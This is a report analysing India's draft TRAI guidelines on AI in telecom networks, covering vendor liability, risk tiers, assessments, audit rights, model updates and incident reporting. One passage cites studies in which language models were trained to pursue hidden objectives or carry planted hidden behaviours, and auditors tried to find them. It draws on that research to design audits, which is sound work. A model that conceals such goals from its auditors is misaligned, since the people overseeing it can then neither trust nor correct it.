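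The Attorney General also offered a compromise under which TRAI would apply the rule only to dropped calls that were the operator's fault, about 63% of the total. The Court refused. According to the summary in Supreme Court Cases' *Cellular Operators Association of India v. Telecom Regulatory Authority of India*, the rule was clearly worded and based on the assumption that the operator alone was at fault, so adding an exception would have required the judges to write a new rule.

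On 11 May 2016 the Court struck the regulation down. Its central holding on fault was that strict penal liability based on the mistaken view that the operator was entirely at fault was "manifestly arbitrary and unreasonable" (India Environment Portal, *Judgement of the Supreme Court of India regarding call drop compensation*, 2016). The Court also objected that a consumer who had caused the drop would receive an undeserved windfall. It concluded overall that the regulation was "ultra vires, arbitrary, unreasonable and non-transparent" (quoted in Taneja and Anthony, *Relief for telcos, SC strikes down Trai's penalty on call drops*). "Ultra vires" means that TRAI had exceeded its legal powers.

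### Penalising an operator for a vendor's error

Suppose TRAI made the AI guidelines binding and added a fixed penalty for every customer whom an operator's AI wrongly blocked. The operator in the earlier example, whose vendor had installed a faulty spam-filter update without testing it, would have to pay however careful it had been. It would cite the 2016 ruling and would have a good argument, because TRAI would again be imposing an automatic payment on a company that might not be at fault.

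The operator could also cite TRAI's own words, as the operators did with the 36.9% figure. EconoTimes reports that TRAI's reasons for the draft include deliberate attacks on AI systems and shifts in model behaviour. An attack is by definition someone else's act, and a model may change because its vendor altered it remotely. A rule that blamed the operator alone for every such failure would contradict TRAI's account of the causes.

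However, the draft differs from the 2015 regulation. According to press accounts, it sets no fine and requires no payment to consumers. Reporting and explaining an outage is a much lighter burden than paying for it, and the duty to do so does not depend on any assumption about fault. The Court objected to a penalty, so its objection would not prevent TRAI from asking an operator to account for a failure that its vendor caused.

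An operator also has more control over a vendor than over a customer in a lift or a municipality that refuses a tower, because it chooses the vendor, signs the contract and decides whether to keep using the system. TRAI can fairly argue that failing to choose or supervise a vendor properly is the operator's own fault. This argument is strong when the operator skipped its checks, but much weaker when the defect was undetectable or when only one company makes the product and will not let customers inspect it. The 2016 case was not about suppliers' errors, so the Court did not decide how far an operator is at fault for them.

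If the DoT put the duty in the operators' licences, it would also remove their argument that the licences do not provide for it, though a court could still ask whether the condition was arbitrary.

TRAI would be safest making any penalty depend on an inquiry in which the operator could show how it had tested and supervised the system. It would also need to reconcile the penalty with its existing quality standards. If an AI fault caused an outage but the operator still met its monthly target for network availability, fining the operator would raise the same problem as making it pay for each dropped call within the 2% allowance.

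Whether the duty could be enforced also depends on the procedure TRAI follows. In 2015 TRAI issued a final regulation six weeks after its consultation paper, with an open meeting in between, and the operators complained that it had never explained why it rejected their objections. The Court held that TRAI had breached its duty of transparency under section 11(4) of the TRAI Act. If operators object to the draft AI guidelines because they cannot control their vendors, TRAI should answer that point in writing before it makes anything binding.

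### AI duties in the spam rules

TRAI's treatment of spam shows how it could give AI duties firmer legal force. It ordered operators in February to use AI spam filters, then proposed adding provisions on AI detection to its regulations. Board Stewardship's *Telecom Regulatory Authority Of India Proposes Amendment To Spam Call Rules* (2026) identifies the proposal as the Third Amendment to the 2018 regulations on commercial communications. TRAI asked for comments by 12 April 2026 and replies to them by 27 April.

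Like the AI guidelines, the amendment was only a draft when TRAI published it. But if TRAI adopts it, the new provisions will become part of regulations that operators must already obey and that carry financial disincentives. In a February 2025 amendment, TRAI set these at ₹2 lakh, ₹5 lakh and then ₹10 lakh for successive cases of misreporting the amount of spam.

The legal basis for spam rules is also clearer. They protect consumers of a telecom service and cover one well-defined task, so TRAI does not have to show that it can regulate everything an operator does with AI. TRAI can also measure how well a filter works, for example by counting complaints about spam that the filter missed. There is no comparable measure for a model that recommends where to build a tower.

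Even under the binding spam regulations, if a vendor's filter fails, TRAI can act against the operator but not against the company that wrote the software. The operator could argue that holding it responsible is unfair because TRAI ordered it to use AI for this task, an argument it would not have under the general guidelines. TRAI would answer that the operator could still choose which filter to buy, test it before relying on it and replace it if it performed badly.

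## What an operator would have to check before buying and using AI

Under the draft, an operator would have to assign an AI system to a risk tier, carry out validation, conformity and impact assessments, and get a designated officer's approval before using it. According to Business Standard's *Trai proposes AI governance framework, accountability rules for telcos* (2026), TRAI proposed these checks because AI may bring new risks into networks if operators deploy it without due diligence.

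Press accounts name these steps without defining them, and tie them to the use of AI rather than its purchase. An operator could therefore sign a contract before assessing the system, but it might then have paid for something its own officer could not approve. To avoid this, operators would probably put most of their questions in the tender, while bidders are still competing.

Suppose an operator wants a traffic-management system for 300 cells in and around a mid-sized town. Every 15 minutes, the vendor's system forecasts demand in each cell. It can then move processing capacity from a quiet cell to a busy one, or change radio settings so that phones at the edge of a full cell connect to a neighbouring cell. The operator also wants a chatbot to answer routine questions about bills and plans. It expects to put the chatbot in a lower tier.

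### Information to request in the tender

The operator can study its own network and customers without help, but it needs the vendor to tell it how a model was trained and where the model has failed before. Although no press account lists documents that vendors would have to supply, an operator that took the assessments seriously would need roughly the following.

| Information from the vendor | Traffic-management system | Chatbot |
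|---|---|---|
| Training data | Which networks and years the data came from, and whether they included power cuts and festival crowds | Whether the data included real telecom complaints, and in which languages |
| Test results | Effect on dropped calls and speeds in each cell, not just on average | Share of correct answers on bills, plans and SIM replacement |
| Known failure conditions | Sudden loss of a neighbouring cell; late or missing measurements | Ambiguous requests; offers that have recently changed |
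| Performance in India | Results from crowded Indian cells with a mix of old and new handsets | Results for each language offered, including Hindi typed in Latin letters |
| Other suppliers | Cloud hosting; connections to other makers' base stations | The company that runs the underlying language model, and where it processes customers' data |

A vendor may refuse to hand over training data, especially data from other operators' networks, but it can still describe the data and say what is missing from it. A vendor that resells another company's model may not know these details, and the operator should find that out before signing a contract.

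If a bidder refuses to answer, the operator could do more testing or limit what it uses the system for. For the traffic system, though, the operator's tests cannot fully replace the vendor's record of past failures. A fault that occurs about once a year in a network has roughly a 92% chance of not appearing during a one-month trial. A vendor with the same system in 30 networks would expect to see that fault about 30 times a year.

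### Choosing a risk tier

Press accounts of the draft give no thresholds for its tier criteria, such as a number of affected customers. They also mention no rule for classifying a system that ranks high on one criterion, such as financial effect, and low on another, such as effect on consumers.

Kumar gives traffic management as an example of a likely high-risk use, but the tier should depend on what the operator lets the system do. If the system only sends recommendations to an engineer, the engineer can reject a bad one before it affects the network. If it changes settings in 300 cells by itself, nobody may notice a mistake until customers complain. The same product can often work either way, so the operator would do better to classify the intended use than the product.

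The operator can judge for itself how much the 300 cells matter, but it needs the vendor to list every setting the system can change, including through functions the operator does not plan to switch on.

The chatbot starts in a lower tier because a wrong answer about a data plan affects one customer, who can usually ask again. That tier would be hard to justify if the operator let the chatbot block lost SIM cards or close complaints, or made it the only way to reach the company. The operator makes these choices itself, so to classify the chatbot it needs little from the vendor beyond a list of the actions the chatbot can take in the operator's billing and customer systems.

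The operator chooses the tier and pays for any extra work a higher tier brings, so it has some reason to choose a lower one. Press accounts don't mention any duty to get TRAI's agreement to a classification. But if a "low-risk" system later cut off service to a town, the operator would have to report the incident, and TRAI would probably ask how it had chosen the tier. The operator could answer more easily if it had written down its reasons when it classified the system.

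### Validation

In engineering standards, validating a system means gathering evidence that it does its intended job in the conditions where people will use it. Kumar describes the draft's check before deployment similarly, saying the company must find out whether the system works correctly, produces fair results and functions reliably. The press accounts don't include a passing threshold for any of these.

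The operator's engineers could begin testing the traffic system by feeding it last year's network records and comparing its decisions with what happened on, for example, the night of a big festival. They could then connect it to live data but block its commands, and watch what it would have done. Neither test shows how phones and neighbouring cells respond when the system changes a setting. The operator can learn that only by letting it control a few real cells.

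A live trial on 20 cells affects customers, so it seems to count as using the AI. But the operator needs the trial results to finish validating the AI, which it must do before using it. TRAI could solve this problem by expressly allowing limited trials. Without such a rule, a careful operator would ask the designated officer to approve the trial separately.

TRAI also warns, according to Business Standard, about poor supervision of "autonomous learning and systemic interactions". Such an interaction could easily arise in the example. Another vendor's energy-saving feature might put a quiet cell to sleep just as the traffic system starts sending phones to it. Both products would be working as intended, and neither vendor could have found the fault by testing its own product alone. Only the operator has both in one network, so it would have to test them together. It would need each vendor to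 explain what triggers its system and how fast the system acts.

TRAI is also concerned about deliberate attacks. To test the system's resistance to them, engineers could send it false load reports for a few cells and see whether it takes capacity away from a crowded hospital. If the vendor has already run tests like this, the operator should ask for the results, including the failures.

The operator can validate the chatbot mostly on its own. Staff could collect a few hundred real questions in each language the chatbot will offer, remove the customers' names, put the questions to the chatbot, and mark its answers. They should not rely on the vendor's overall accuracy figure, because good results in English can hide poor ones in Odia. They also need to know the exact version of the underlying model they are testing, since the results may not hold after the vendor changes it.

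### Conformity assessment and India's existing checks

A conformity assessment checks a product against specified requirements, but press accounts do not identify the requirements here. The operator could write its own specification into the tender and check the system against that, but this would repeat much of the validation. An outside standard would be more useful, but India's existing rules supply only part of one.

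An operator buying network equipment first has to check that it meets the DoT's trusted-source rules. Since June 2021, licence conditions have allowed operators to connect new equipment only if the government's designated authority, the National Cyber Security Coordinator, has approved the source and the product as trusted. The review covers where the equipment and its critical components come from and whether they could endanger national security. It does not test how AI behaves, so a traffic system from a trusted company could still send phones to cells that have no spare capacity.

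Equipment must also pass the Mandatory Testing and Certification of Telecom Equipment regime. According to *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (2025), this mainly covers electromagnetic interference and compatibility, safety, and traditional telecom security. The paper calls for new tests of fairness, robustness and AI-specific security risks before deployment, which suggests the regime did not have them in 2025. A base station containing AI can therefore be certified even if no laboratory has examined the AI's decisions. If the traffic system were software on ordinary servers, it might not need a certificate.

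The DoT's Telecommunication Engineering Centre (TEC) has a voluntary standard for testing AI behaviour, but it covers only fairness. Agarwal, Kumar and Nene (2025), two of whom work at TEC, describe the process in *Enhancements for Developing a Comprehensive AI Fairness Assessment Standard*. The assessor first uses a questionnaire to rate the risk of bias as high, medium or low, then chooses fairness measures and thresholds, and finally tests the system in different scenarios.

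One of the measures is statistical parity difference, the gap between two groups in the share of people who get a favourable result. In the example, suppose 70% of customers live in the town and 30% in nearby villages. Before the trial, 92% of town customers and 90% of village customers get a usable connection at the busiest hour. With the system switched on, the figures are 96% and 84%. The overall share rises from 91.4% to 92.4%, so the vendor could truthfully report an improvement. But the gap between town and village has grown from 2 percentage points to 12, because the system has moved capacity from the villages to the town.

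Agarwal and colleagues warn about this kind of bias in future 6G networks, where AI could allocate resources unfairly by location or type of device. The standard's usual test groups are based on race, gender or age, which a traffic system does not normally record. The operator would have to define groups by location or device instead, and decide how large a gap between them it would accept.

The standard also produces a combined Fairness Score, where a value near 1 means little bias. The score would make bids easier to compare, but a system can score well overall and still produce a bad result for one group, so the operator should also ask for the Bias Index for each attribute.

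Even for fairness, the standard fits only part of the traffic system. In 2025 it focused on data in tables and on supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers. It would fit a model that forecasts tomorrow's load from past records, but not a component that learns by trial and error which cells to adjust. It fits the chatbot even less well, because large language models work with free text. Agarwal and colleagues propose extending it to such models with tests such as swapping "he" and "she" in a sentence and comparing the results. An Indian operator would also have to test whether the chatbot serves Tamil speakers as well as Hindi speakers.

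*A five-layer framework for AI governance* (2025) describes the opening questionnaire as a self-assessment that covers the system's components, data types and models. An operator cannot easily assess components it has never seen, so the vendor of a bought system would have to fill in much of the form. The operator should also not copy the questionnaire's result into the draft's risk tier, because TEC's "high" refers only to the risk of bias. A system with a low risk of bias could still take down a network.

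For the traffic system, robustness matters more than fairness. A robust system keeps working when its inputs are unusual, faulty or hostile. Niraj Verma, a DoT official, said in 2024 that TEC was developing a robustness standard, according to BharatNet's *DoT Says, India Leading the Way in Drafting Global Standards*. In September 2025, *A five-layer framework for AI governance* described the standard as still under development and covering AI in telecom networks and digital infrastructure. A finished version would be the obvious standard to use in the traffic system's conformity assessment.

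Some bidders may offer a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. The certificate is evidence that the vendor has procedures for risk and quality, but not evidence of how a particular product behaves in a crowded Indian network cell.

Jio raised a version of this problem four years before the draft, when its telecom company told TRAI that an advisory body should develop principles of responsible AI before TRAI considered making recommendations (RJIL, 2022). India has since adopted national principles, but an engineer cannot test a system against a principle such as "people first". The national guidelines' action plan relies on the AI Safety Institute for technical validation, so the institute could in time turn the principles into tests. Until then, a conformity assessment would mostly mean collecting the certificates that the equipment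 needs anyway and checking the system against the operator's own specification.

### Impact assessment

An impact assessment sets out whom the system could harm, how badly, and what the operator could do about it. It covers harm from a system that works as intended as well as from one that fails, so it includes the loss of village capacity in the example. Because the choice of tier also depends partly on effects on consumers, the operator could make a rough estimate of harm to set the tier and a detailed one afterwards. It is unclear from press accounts whether the operator would have to consult customers, publish the assessment, or cancel a deployment if the likely harm was too great.

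The operator already has most of the information it needs, such as which cells serve hospitals and which villages have only one cell and no backup. It needs to learn from the vendor how far one bad decision can spread and how quickly staff can undo it. If the system acts every 15 minutes, and staff take 40 minutes to notice a fault and regain control, it could make three rounds of bad changes. The operator might therefore limit it to changing 20 cells per round, so that a fault would reach at most 60 of the 300 cells before staff stopped it.

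According to The Pioneer, Lahoti also cautioned in his September speech that greater intelligence should not create "new single points of failure". If the traffic system runs in the vendor's cloud, the connection to that cloud could be one. The operator can test this by cutting the connection at a quiet hour and watching what the cells do. They must return safely to fixed settings rather than keep their last ones, because settings that suit the town at midnight could be badly wrong by noon. Either the vendor or the operator has to build this in.

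The most likely harm from the chatbot is that a customer pays the wrong amount or gives up on a valid complaint. An easy way to reach a human agent would limit most of this harm. The operator would still need the vendor to explain who receives the conversation text, since customers will type in phone numbers and payment details.

### The designated officer's approval

The press accounts do not say how senior the designated officer must be, what the officer must know about AI, or whether the officer may belong to the AI Governance and Safety Committee. They also do not say whether a large operator such as Jio, where one person could hardly examine every model, may appoint several officers.

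The approving officer's independence matters more than their rank. If the officer is the network chief who chose the traffic system and has promised savings from it, approval may be a formality. The operator could give the decision to someone outside the department buying the system, but someone from the legal department might not understand the test results. Choosing an officer from outside the network team and having an engineer advise them would be a workable compromise.

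In the example, the officer would receive the tier and the reasons for it, the three assessments, and a list of questions that the vendor did not answer. That list may be the most useful item, because it shows which risks the operator is taking on trust. The officer could refuse, approve the system for all 300 cells, or approve it with limits. A cautious approval might run like this:

- For the first month, the system controls 20 cells and an engineer confirms each change.
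- It then runs without confirmation, but only in those cells, and the operator compares them with similar cells elsewhere.
- It moves to all 300 cells if dropped calls have not risen and the gap between town and villages stays below a limit that the officer has set.
- The 20-cell limit on each round of changes stays in place throughout.

This matches Baburajan's view that operators may need to evaluate the risks of network automation before they expand it. It also gives the operator something to show TRAI if the system later fails. The chatbot's file could be a few pages long, with one approval for each language that passed its test.

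Approval before use is awkward to require for systems already in use. Baburajan expects the four large operators to check existing as well as future AI against the proposals. Press accounts do not say whether the officer would have to approve systems already running, or how long the operator would have to get that approval. If existing systems needed approval, operators would first have to find them all. Baburajan suggests that the draft could encourage operators to keep inventories of their AI, and an inventory may turn up features that came with network equipment and that nobody thought of as AI purchases.

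### Small vendors, small operators and the risk tiers

Much of the cost of assessing an AI system is the same whatever the contract's size. If an assessment cost ₹20 lakh, it would add 2% to the cost of a ₹10 crore purchase but double the cost of a ₹20 lakh one. An operator might decide that the cheaper product was not worth assessing, even if it was better.

Small vendors would also have to produce the documents. Nokia and Ericsson can give this work to specialist staff, but at a ten-person start-up, a long questionnaire from Airtel would probably take an engineer away from improving the product, and Jio may then send a different one. Many companies could face this, since PIB says that nearly 90% of Indian start-ups use AI in some form. A start-up that relies on a large company's model cannot answer questions about the training data, so it would have to pass them on to that company, which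 may ignore them.

Under the draft, a small vendor with good test results would have a better chance against a well-known one. At present, an operator may choose a large supplier simply because nobody will blame it for that choice. The draft could help or hurt start-ups, and a lot would depend on whether operators read the test results or just count certificates.

Press accounts mention no exemption for small operators, so a local internet provider that bought a chatbot would apparently need a board-approved policy, a committee and a designated officer. The same few people might fill all these roles. The provider would have fewer engineers to run tests than a large operator, and less power to demand information from a vendor. It would probably buy a standard product and accept whatever documents came with it.

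Risk tiers are useful because they let an operator save its effort for systems that could do serious damage, and the chatbot shows how this might work. But the press accounts do not report which steps a low-risk system could skip. Kumar writes that companies would have to make their checks before deploying "any AI system", and EconoTimes reports that the officer would approve each one. On that reading, a low tier would shorten the paperwork but not remove any of the steps. The operator would also have to learn a fair amount about a system before it could show that the tier should be low.

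Tiers would not help a start-up whose only product was a traffic-management system, because that product would be in the high tier from its first sale. A shared questionnaire would help more. If the operators agreed on one, perhaps through COAI, the start-up could answer it once and give every customer the same test results. Each operator would then need to test only what differs in its own network. For low-risk systems, TRAI could let the operator record the tier and a short test, and let the officer approve a class of similar tools at once.

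## What an operator would need to see after purchase: audit rights, updates and incident records

An audit right lets a customer inspect or test a vendor's system, or obtain records about it. No press account of the draft mentions such a right. An operator would still struggle to meet its duties without some access to the system it had bought, because many of those duties continue after the designated officer has approved it.

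Kumar reports that employees would have to monitor AI systems and intervene when a decision is wrong, and that the AI Governance and Safety Committee would review the systems' performance and make sure problems are fixed. In the traffic-management example, an engineer can't intervene without seeing which cells the system is changing. The operator also can't reassess a modified version it doesn't know about, or investigate an outage if the only useful records are on the vendor's servers.

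The vendor, however, owes the operator only what their contract provides. The Pioneer reported that Lahoti said in his September speech that auditability would remain critical as networks become more autonomous, but his speech gives operators no rights against their vendors. Operators would probably ask for audit rights in new contracts. Adding them to existing contracts would be harder. If a contract has three years left and gives no access to logs, the operator would have to renegotiate it, and the vendor could ask for something in return.

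### Four levels of access

How much an operator needs to see depends on the duty it is trying to meet. Each row of the table includes the access in the rows above it.

| Access | What the operator can see or do | Duty it helps to meet |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Read the system's answers, decisions and commands | Basic monitoring; noticing and recording an incident |
| Logs and configuration | See the inputs, settings, version numbers and times of changes | Stepping in at the right point; investigating most incidents |
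| Test access | Run its own test cases on a version that is not serving customers | Reassessing a modified system before use |
| Weights, code or training data | Examine the numbers the model learned, the software around it or the data it learned from | Investigating a fault that tests can't explain |

An operator can collect an AI system's outputs without much help from the vendor. The traffic system sends its commands to the operator's own base stations, which can record every one. For the chatbot, the operator could pass all conversations through its own software and keep a copy. These records might show that the traffic system took capacity from 60 village cells one morning, but not whether it acted on a late measurement, a wrong setting or a bad forecast.

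The vendor's logs would usually settle that, if they still exist. Since 2022 CERT-In, the government's computer emergency response team, has required companies to keep system logs for 180 days. But an ordinary server log may leave out the model's inputs and version number, so the contract should list what the vendor has to record. If the vendor deletes those details after 30 days and the operator first notices the villages' poor service in a quarterly review, the operator will have little left to investigate.

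Logs cover only what has already happened. To reassess a new version, the operator's engineers need to run it on difficult cases, such as last year's festival crowds or false load reports, before it controls any real cells.

*Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* warns of a flaw that an operator's standard testing would not reveal. It also cites Ericsson's observation that past investment often gives some areas better infrastructure and different usage data, which can skew what a model learns. That could be why the traffic system favours the town over the villages. Test access would be enough to find the favouritism, but the training data might show its cause and whether retraining on different records would fix it.

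Recent research on language models gives some idea of what an auditor loses with limited access. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein, Bricken and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which four teams were asked to work out what was wrong with a model trained to pursue a concealed aim. The three teams that had the weights and training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only question the model, failed. The experiment involved only one model and four teams, so the result is suggestive at best.

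*AuditBench* (2026) points partly the other way. Sheshadri and colleagues planted hidden behaviours in 56 language models and gave an automated investigator tools for finding them. Tools for looking inside the models sometimes helped, but the investigator did best with tools that sent the models a wide variety of prompts. An operator may therefore gain more from a few weeks of thorough testing than from a copy of the weights its staff cannot interpret. Both studies are more relevant to the chatbot than to the traffic system.

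A sensible operator would probably ask every vendor for logs and ask for access to test high-risk systems. It could reserve the right to have an outside expert inspect the weights, code or training data after a serious incident that nobody can otherwise explain. Demanding the weights of a chatbot that answers questions about data plans would waste bargaining power.

### When a vendor changes the model

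A silent update to a cloud-hosted system could put the operator in breach of the duty to assess modifications in advance.

Press accounts do not define "modification", and counting every change as one would be unworkable. A vendor might correct a spelling mistake in a menu, close a security hole, retrain the forecasting model or move the chatbot to a newer language model. Some systems keep learning from new data and would need a fresh assessment every day. TRAI could instead define a modification by its effect, for example as any update that changes more than 1% of the system's decisions on an agreed set of past cases. The vendor could run that comparison before releasing an update. If TRAI leaves the word undefined, operators and vendors could write a similar test into their contracts, though TRAI would not have to accept it.

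An operator can't count on noticing an update that the vendor doesn't announce. For software on its own servers, it can check whether the checksum of the program files has changed. With a cloud model, it usually has to rely on the vendor to say which version is running. If staff asked a cloud chatbot 400 new questions each week and the share of correct answers fell from 92% to 88%, the cause could be an update, or it could be chance, since two samples of that size can differ by 4 percentage points without any change to the model.

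Cai, Shi, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, studied how a customer could tell that a provider had quietly substituted another model for the one it advertised. Tests that relied only on the model's text output had trouble detecting subtle substitutions, such as a compressed copy of the same model. An operator is therefore better off with a contractual promise about updates, backed by access to the vendor's release records, than with detection alone.

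The simplest promise a vendor could make is to give notice of updates. It might have to announce each one 30 days ahead, describe what it changes and supply its own test results. This would slow the vendor down, and a security fix can't wait 30 days while attackers exploit the flaw. The contract could let the vendor install urgent fixes at once and have the operator test them afterwards. On a literal reading of the draft, though, the operator would then have assessed the modification too late, so TRAI would need to allow for emergencies.

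The operator's staff also need time to assess each update they are notified of. If the vendor updates the traffic system every two weeks and a full assessment takes three weeks, the operator would have to do 78 weeks of assessment work a year for this one product. It would have to agree a shorter test for small changes with the vendor, or ask the vendor to combine them into a few releases a year.

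A version freeze goes further than notice. The vendor has to keep the operator on the version the operator assessed until the operator accepts a new one, so the operator controls the timing of updates. The vendor may end up supporting ten versions for 30 customers and adapting every security fix to each of them, and it will probably charge for this. A chatbot vendor that rents its language model from another company can't promise a freeze for longer than that company keeps the old model available. Performance can also decline during a freeze, since a forecasting model that never changes will become less accurate as people move house and buy new phones.

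A right to roll back lets the operator return to the previous version when an update goes wrong. It is most useful where a mistake spreads quickly, as it would with the traffic system. The vendor has to keep the old version ready to run, and both companies should practise the switch, since a new version may store its data in a form the old one can't read. Going back may also reopen a security hole that the update closed. A rollback corrects only future decisions. If an update to a fraud model wrongly blocked 5,000 SIM cards, somebody would still have to find and reconnect them.

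An operator would have good reason to pay for audit rights, updates and incident records for the traffic system, but notice and an easy way to reach a human agent might be enough for the chatbot.

### From the vendor's alarm to TRAI

Suppose the traffic system has passed its trials and now controls all 300 cells, with the limit of 20 cells for each round of changes still in place. One Tuesday it fails like this:

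- At 1:00 am the vendor installs an update in its cloud.
- At 6:40 the vendor's monitoring raises an alarm because the system's forecasts no longer match demand. The vendor's engineers suspect late measurements from the operator's network and spend 90 minutes checking.
- At 7:30 the system begins to take capacity from village cells, 20 at a time. Calls and data stop working there.
- At 8:10 the vendor tells the operator about the alarm. The operator's engineers block further commands, but the system has already disabled 60 cells.
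- At 8:50 they finish restoring the cells to fixed settings.

The operator would then have to record and investigate the incident, grade its severity, and report it to TRAI if it was critical or high. It could supply most of the basic facts itself, including the times and the cells affected, but to find the cause it would need the vendor's update history, the inputs to the forecasts and probably an interview with the engineers who spent 90 minutes looking in the wrong place. The vendor should have to preserve these records as soon as either company suspects an incident, since routine deletion could otherwise destroy them.

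If the vendor had passed on its alarm at 6:40, the operator could have switched to fixed settings 50 minutes before the first village lost service. A contract that requires notice only of a "confirmed" failure would have allowed the delay. For high-risk systems, operators would do better to require an alert within perhaps 15 minutes of a suspected failure. This will produce some false alarms, and staff who receive ten a week may start to ignore them, so the operator and vendor would have to agree on what is worth an alert.

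Vendors may hesitate to send early warnings that an operator could later use to claim payment. The contract could specify that an alert is not an admission of fault and require the vendor to pass on faults seen at other customers, without naming them. If the same update had failed at another operator at 5:00 am, a warning about that failure would have been more useful than the 6:40 alarm.

### Grading the incident

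Without criteria for the draft's four severity grades, an operator could not yet be sure whether it had to report the outage in the example. Jagran's Hindi report calls the top two grades "extremely serious" and "serious", which does little to distinguish them.

TRAI would need criteria for the duration and kind of harm, as well as for the number of people who lose service. If each of the 60 cells served 400 customers, the outage affected 24,000 people, who together lost about 26,000 customer-hours of service. If a fraud model wrongly blocked 300 migrant workers' SIM cards and nobody corrected the mistake for two weeks, the workers would lose 100,800 customer-hours, almost four times as much. They might also miss wages or bank codes sent to their phones. A threshold of 10,000 affected customers would exclude this second case. An outage that cut off emergency calls should probably get a high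 grade however few people it affected.

The definition of an incident also needs a lower limit. If the chatbot has 50,000 conversations a day and gives a wrong answer in 5% of them, a duty to record and investigate every failure could produce 2,500 investigations a day. The operator could reasonably treat repeated errors with one cause as a single incident, but it is unclear from press accounts whether the draft allows this.

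Contracts signed before TRAI settles the criteria should refer to whatever grades TRAI adopts. They also need a temporary rule, such as requiring the vendor to treat any loss of service, wrongful disconnection or suspected attack as serious until the operator says otherwise. The operator should make the final decision because it would have to defend the grade to TRAI.

### Deadlines in the cyber security rules

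The draft leaves its reporting deadline open, but existing law already sets short deadlines for cyber security incidents. Under the Telecommunications (Telecom Cyber Security) Rules, 2024, an operator must report a security incident to the central government within six hours of becoming aware of it. Within 24 hours of becoming aware, it must also report the number of users affected, the duration, the geographical area, the effect on the network or service, and the steps it has taken or plans to take. CERT-In's 2022 directions also require companies to report listed types of cyber incident, including attacks on AI systems, within six hours of noticing them.

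If an attacker had caused the traffic system's failure with false measurements, these rules would clearly apply. An operator that learned of it at 8:10 am would have until 2:10 pm to file the first report and until 8:10 the next morning to provide the details. The draft would also require it to report the incident to TRAI if its severity was critical or high. One event could then require three reports to three public bodies, and data protection law could also apply if customers' conversations with the chatbot leaked.

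A faulty update with no attacker is harder to classify. The 2024 rules define a security incident broadly, as an event that poses an actual or potential risk to telecom cyber security. It is not obvious that poor forecasting poses such a risk, and even less obvious that unfair treatment of villages does. *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* finds that India's cyber security and data protection rules leave a gap for AI failures of this kind. The draft would partly fill that gap. At 8:10, though, the operator may not know whether it faces an attack or a bad update, so a careful operator would send the first cyber security report anyway and correct it later.

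The government could dispute when the operator became aware. If the vendor only supplies software, what its engineers knew at 6:40 probably doesn't count as the operator's knowledge. But if the vendor also runs the operator's network under a managed-service contract, the government could argue that the people responsible for the network knew at 6:40 and that the six hours began then. Operators should therefore require such contractors to report immediately, even if they allow other vendors longer.

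TRAI could copy the two-stage reporting in the 2024 rules. Six hours is long enough to report which customers lost service, but rarely long enough to find out why a model in another company's cloud behaved as it did. A later deadline for reporting the cause, perhaps 30 days, would make a vendor's help more useful and discourage guesses.

### Databases and TEC's standard

Free Press Journal reports that the draft's databases of AI incidents and user harm must support the investigation, mitigation and resolution of problems. They would therefore need to record more than dates.

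An operator would find it hard to connect the two sets of records. In the earlier spam-filter example, the clinic knew only that its calls weren't going through. The call centre employee who took its complaint might not know that AI had blocked them either, and could file the case as an ordinary network fault. Every automated restriction should therefore leave a note on the customer's account with the system's name, its version and the time. If 40 customers then complained about blocked calls on one morning, the operator could trace the complaints to the same update. A vendor's decision logs would be of little help if the vendor couldn't link them to phone numbers.

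TEC's draft standard for AI incident reports could supply a format for these records. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025), a closely related paper, argues that existing databases are too coarse and inconsistent for useful analysis. It proposes a format with fields for severity, causes and harms. The operator can fill in most of such a record itself, but for vendor-supplied AI it will often have to leave the cause blank until the vendor explains it.

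TRAI could adopt TEC's format for its own reports. Free Press Journal mentions only "a prescribed format", and no press account connects it with TEC. Two official formats for one event would be a nuisance to operators, especially if the formats used "severity" for different scales. Companies might write more candidly in a TEC record, which is meant for learning, than in a report to their regulator.

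The Indian government has also been pursuing a common format internationally. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecom agency, is working on a recommendation for AI incident databases in cable networks. The draft would give operators a machine-readable way to record, classify and exchange incidents, including poor service quality, bias and gaps in accessibility. India's Department of Telecommunications sent its *Proposed revision in draft new Recommendation ITU-T J.AIID-IBC* (2026) to the ITU on 20 June for a meeting in July. The recommendation is narrower than TRAI's draft because it covers cable networks, but its categories would mostly suit mobile networks too.

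A vendor with customers in many countries would prefer an incident-reporting format that works in all of them. One candidate is ISO/IEC 25870, which NIST, the US standards agency, describes as a data model covering both the AI system and the harm. It is meant to complement other reporting schemes, including those for software vulnerabilities and medical devices, and to stay compatible with the OECD's framework. TeckNexus' *A Coalition of 120 Organisations Wants a Standard Way* describes another proposal, for incidents involving AI agents. Buyers could eventually require vendors to use it, but no signed contract includes it yet.

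Even a good format leaves open how the records should be used. *AI Incident Reporting*, from CeRAI, a research centre at IIT Madras, suggests using recorded incidents to recalibrate models and proposes an ombudsman body for AI incident reporting. An operator would need the vendor's cooperation to recalibrate a model. It would also want to limit what the vendor may do with the incident data, since the vendor may be selling the improved model to a competing operator.

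### What vendors would object to

Vendors' most predictable objection is that audits would expose trade secrets. Training methods and code may be most of what a small AI company owns, and an operator that could study them might build its own version. The operator can answer that it can meet most of its duties with only logs and test access. When an incident requires examining the code, an independent auditor could read it on the vendor's premises and give the operator only the findings. This protects the secrets fairly well but leaves the operator relying on the auditor's judgement, so the operator should have a say in choosing the auditor and the questions the auditor must answer.

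The security objection is strongest for spam and fraud filters, because a spammer who learned that a filter reacts to 50 calls an hour would make 49. Each additional copy of the weights or test account also adds a chance of a leak, including from the operator. Vendors could provide an isolated test environment, restrict it to named engineers and record every query. But if a vendor cites security when an operator asks only for the version number of a billing chatbot, security is probably not the real reason.

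Separate audits also burden vendors that have many customers. If 30 operators each spent one week a year auditing the same traffic system, the vendor would host auditors for 30 weeks and mostly answer the same questions. Vendors usually avoid this by paying an independent firm for one thorough audit and giving the report to every customer. Cloud providers already do this with SOC 2 reports, in which an accountant examines a company's controls on matters such as security and confidentiality.

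SOC 2 audits do not normally test whether a model's decisions are good, so a shared AI audit would have to add that. Its report would also have to name the version tested, because a report from March is weak evidence about a model that the vendor retrained in June. The vendor chooses and pays the auditor, who may be lenient in order to be hired again. Operators could reduce that problem by agreeing the scope together and sharing the fee, as some financial firms do when they pool their audits of cloud providers.

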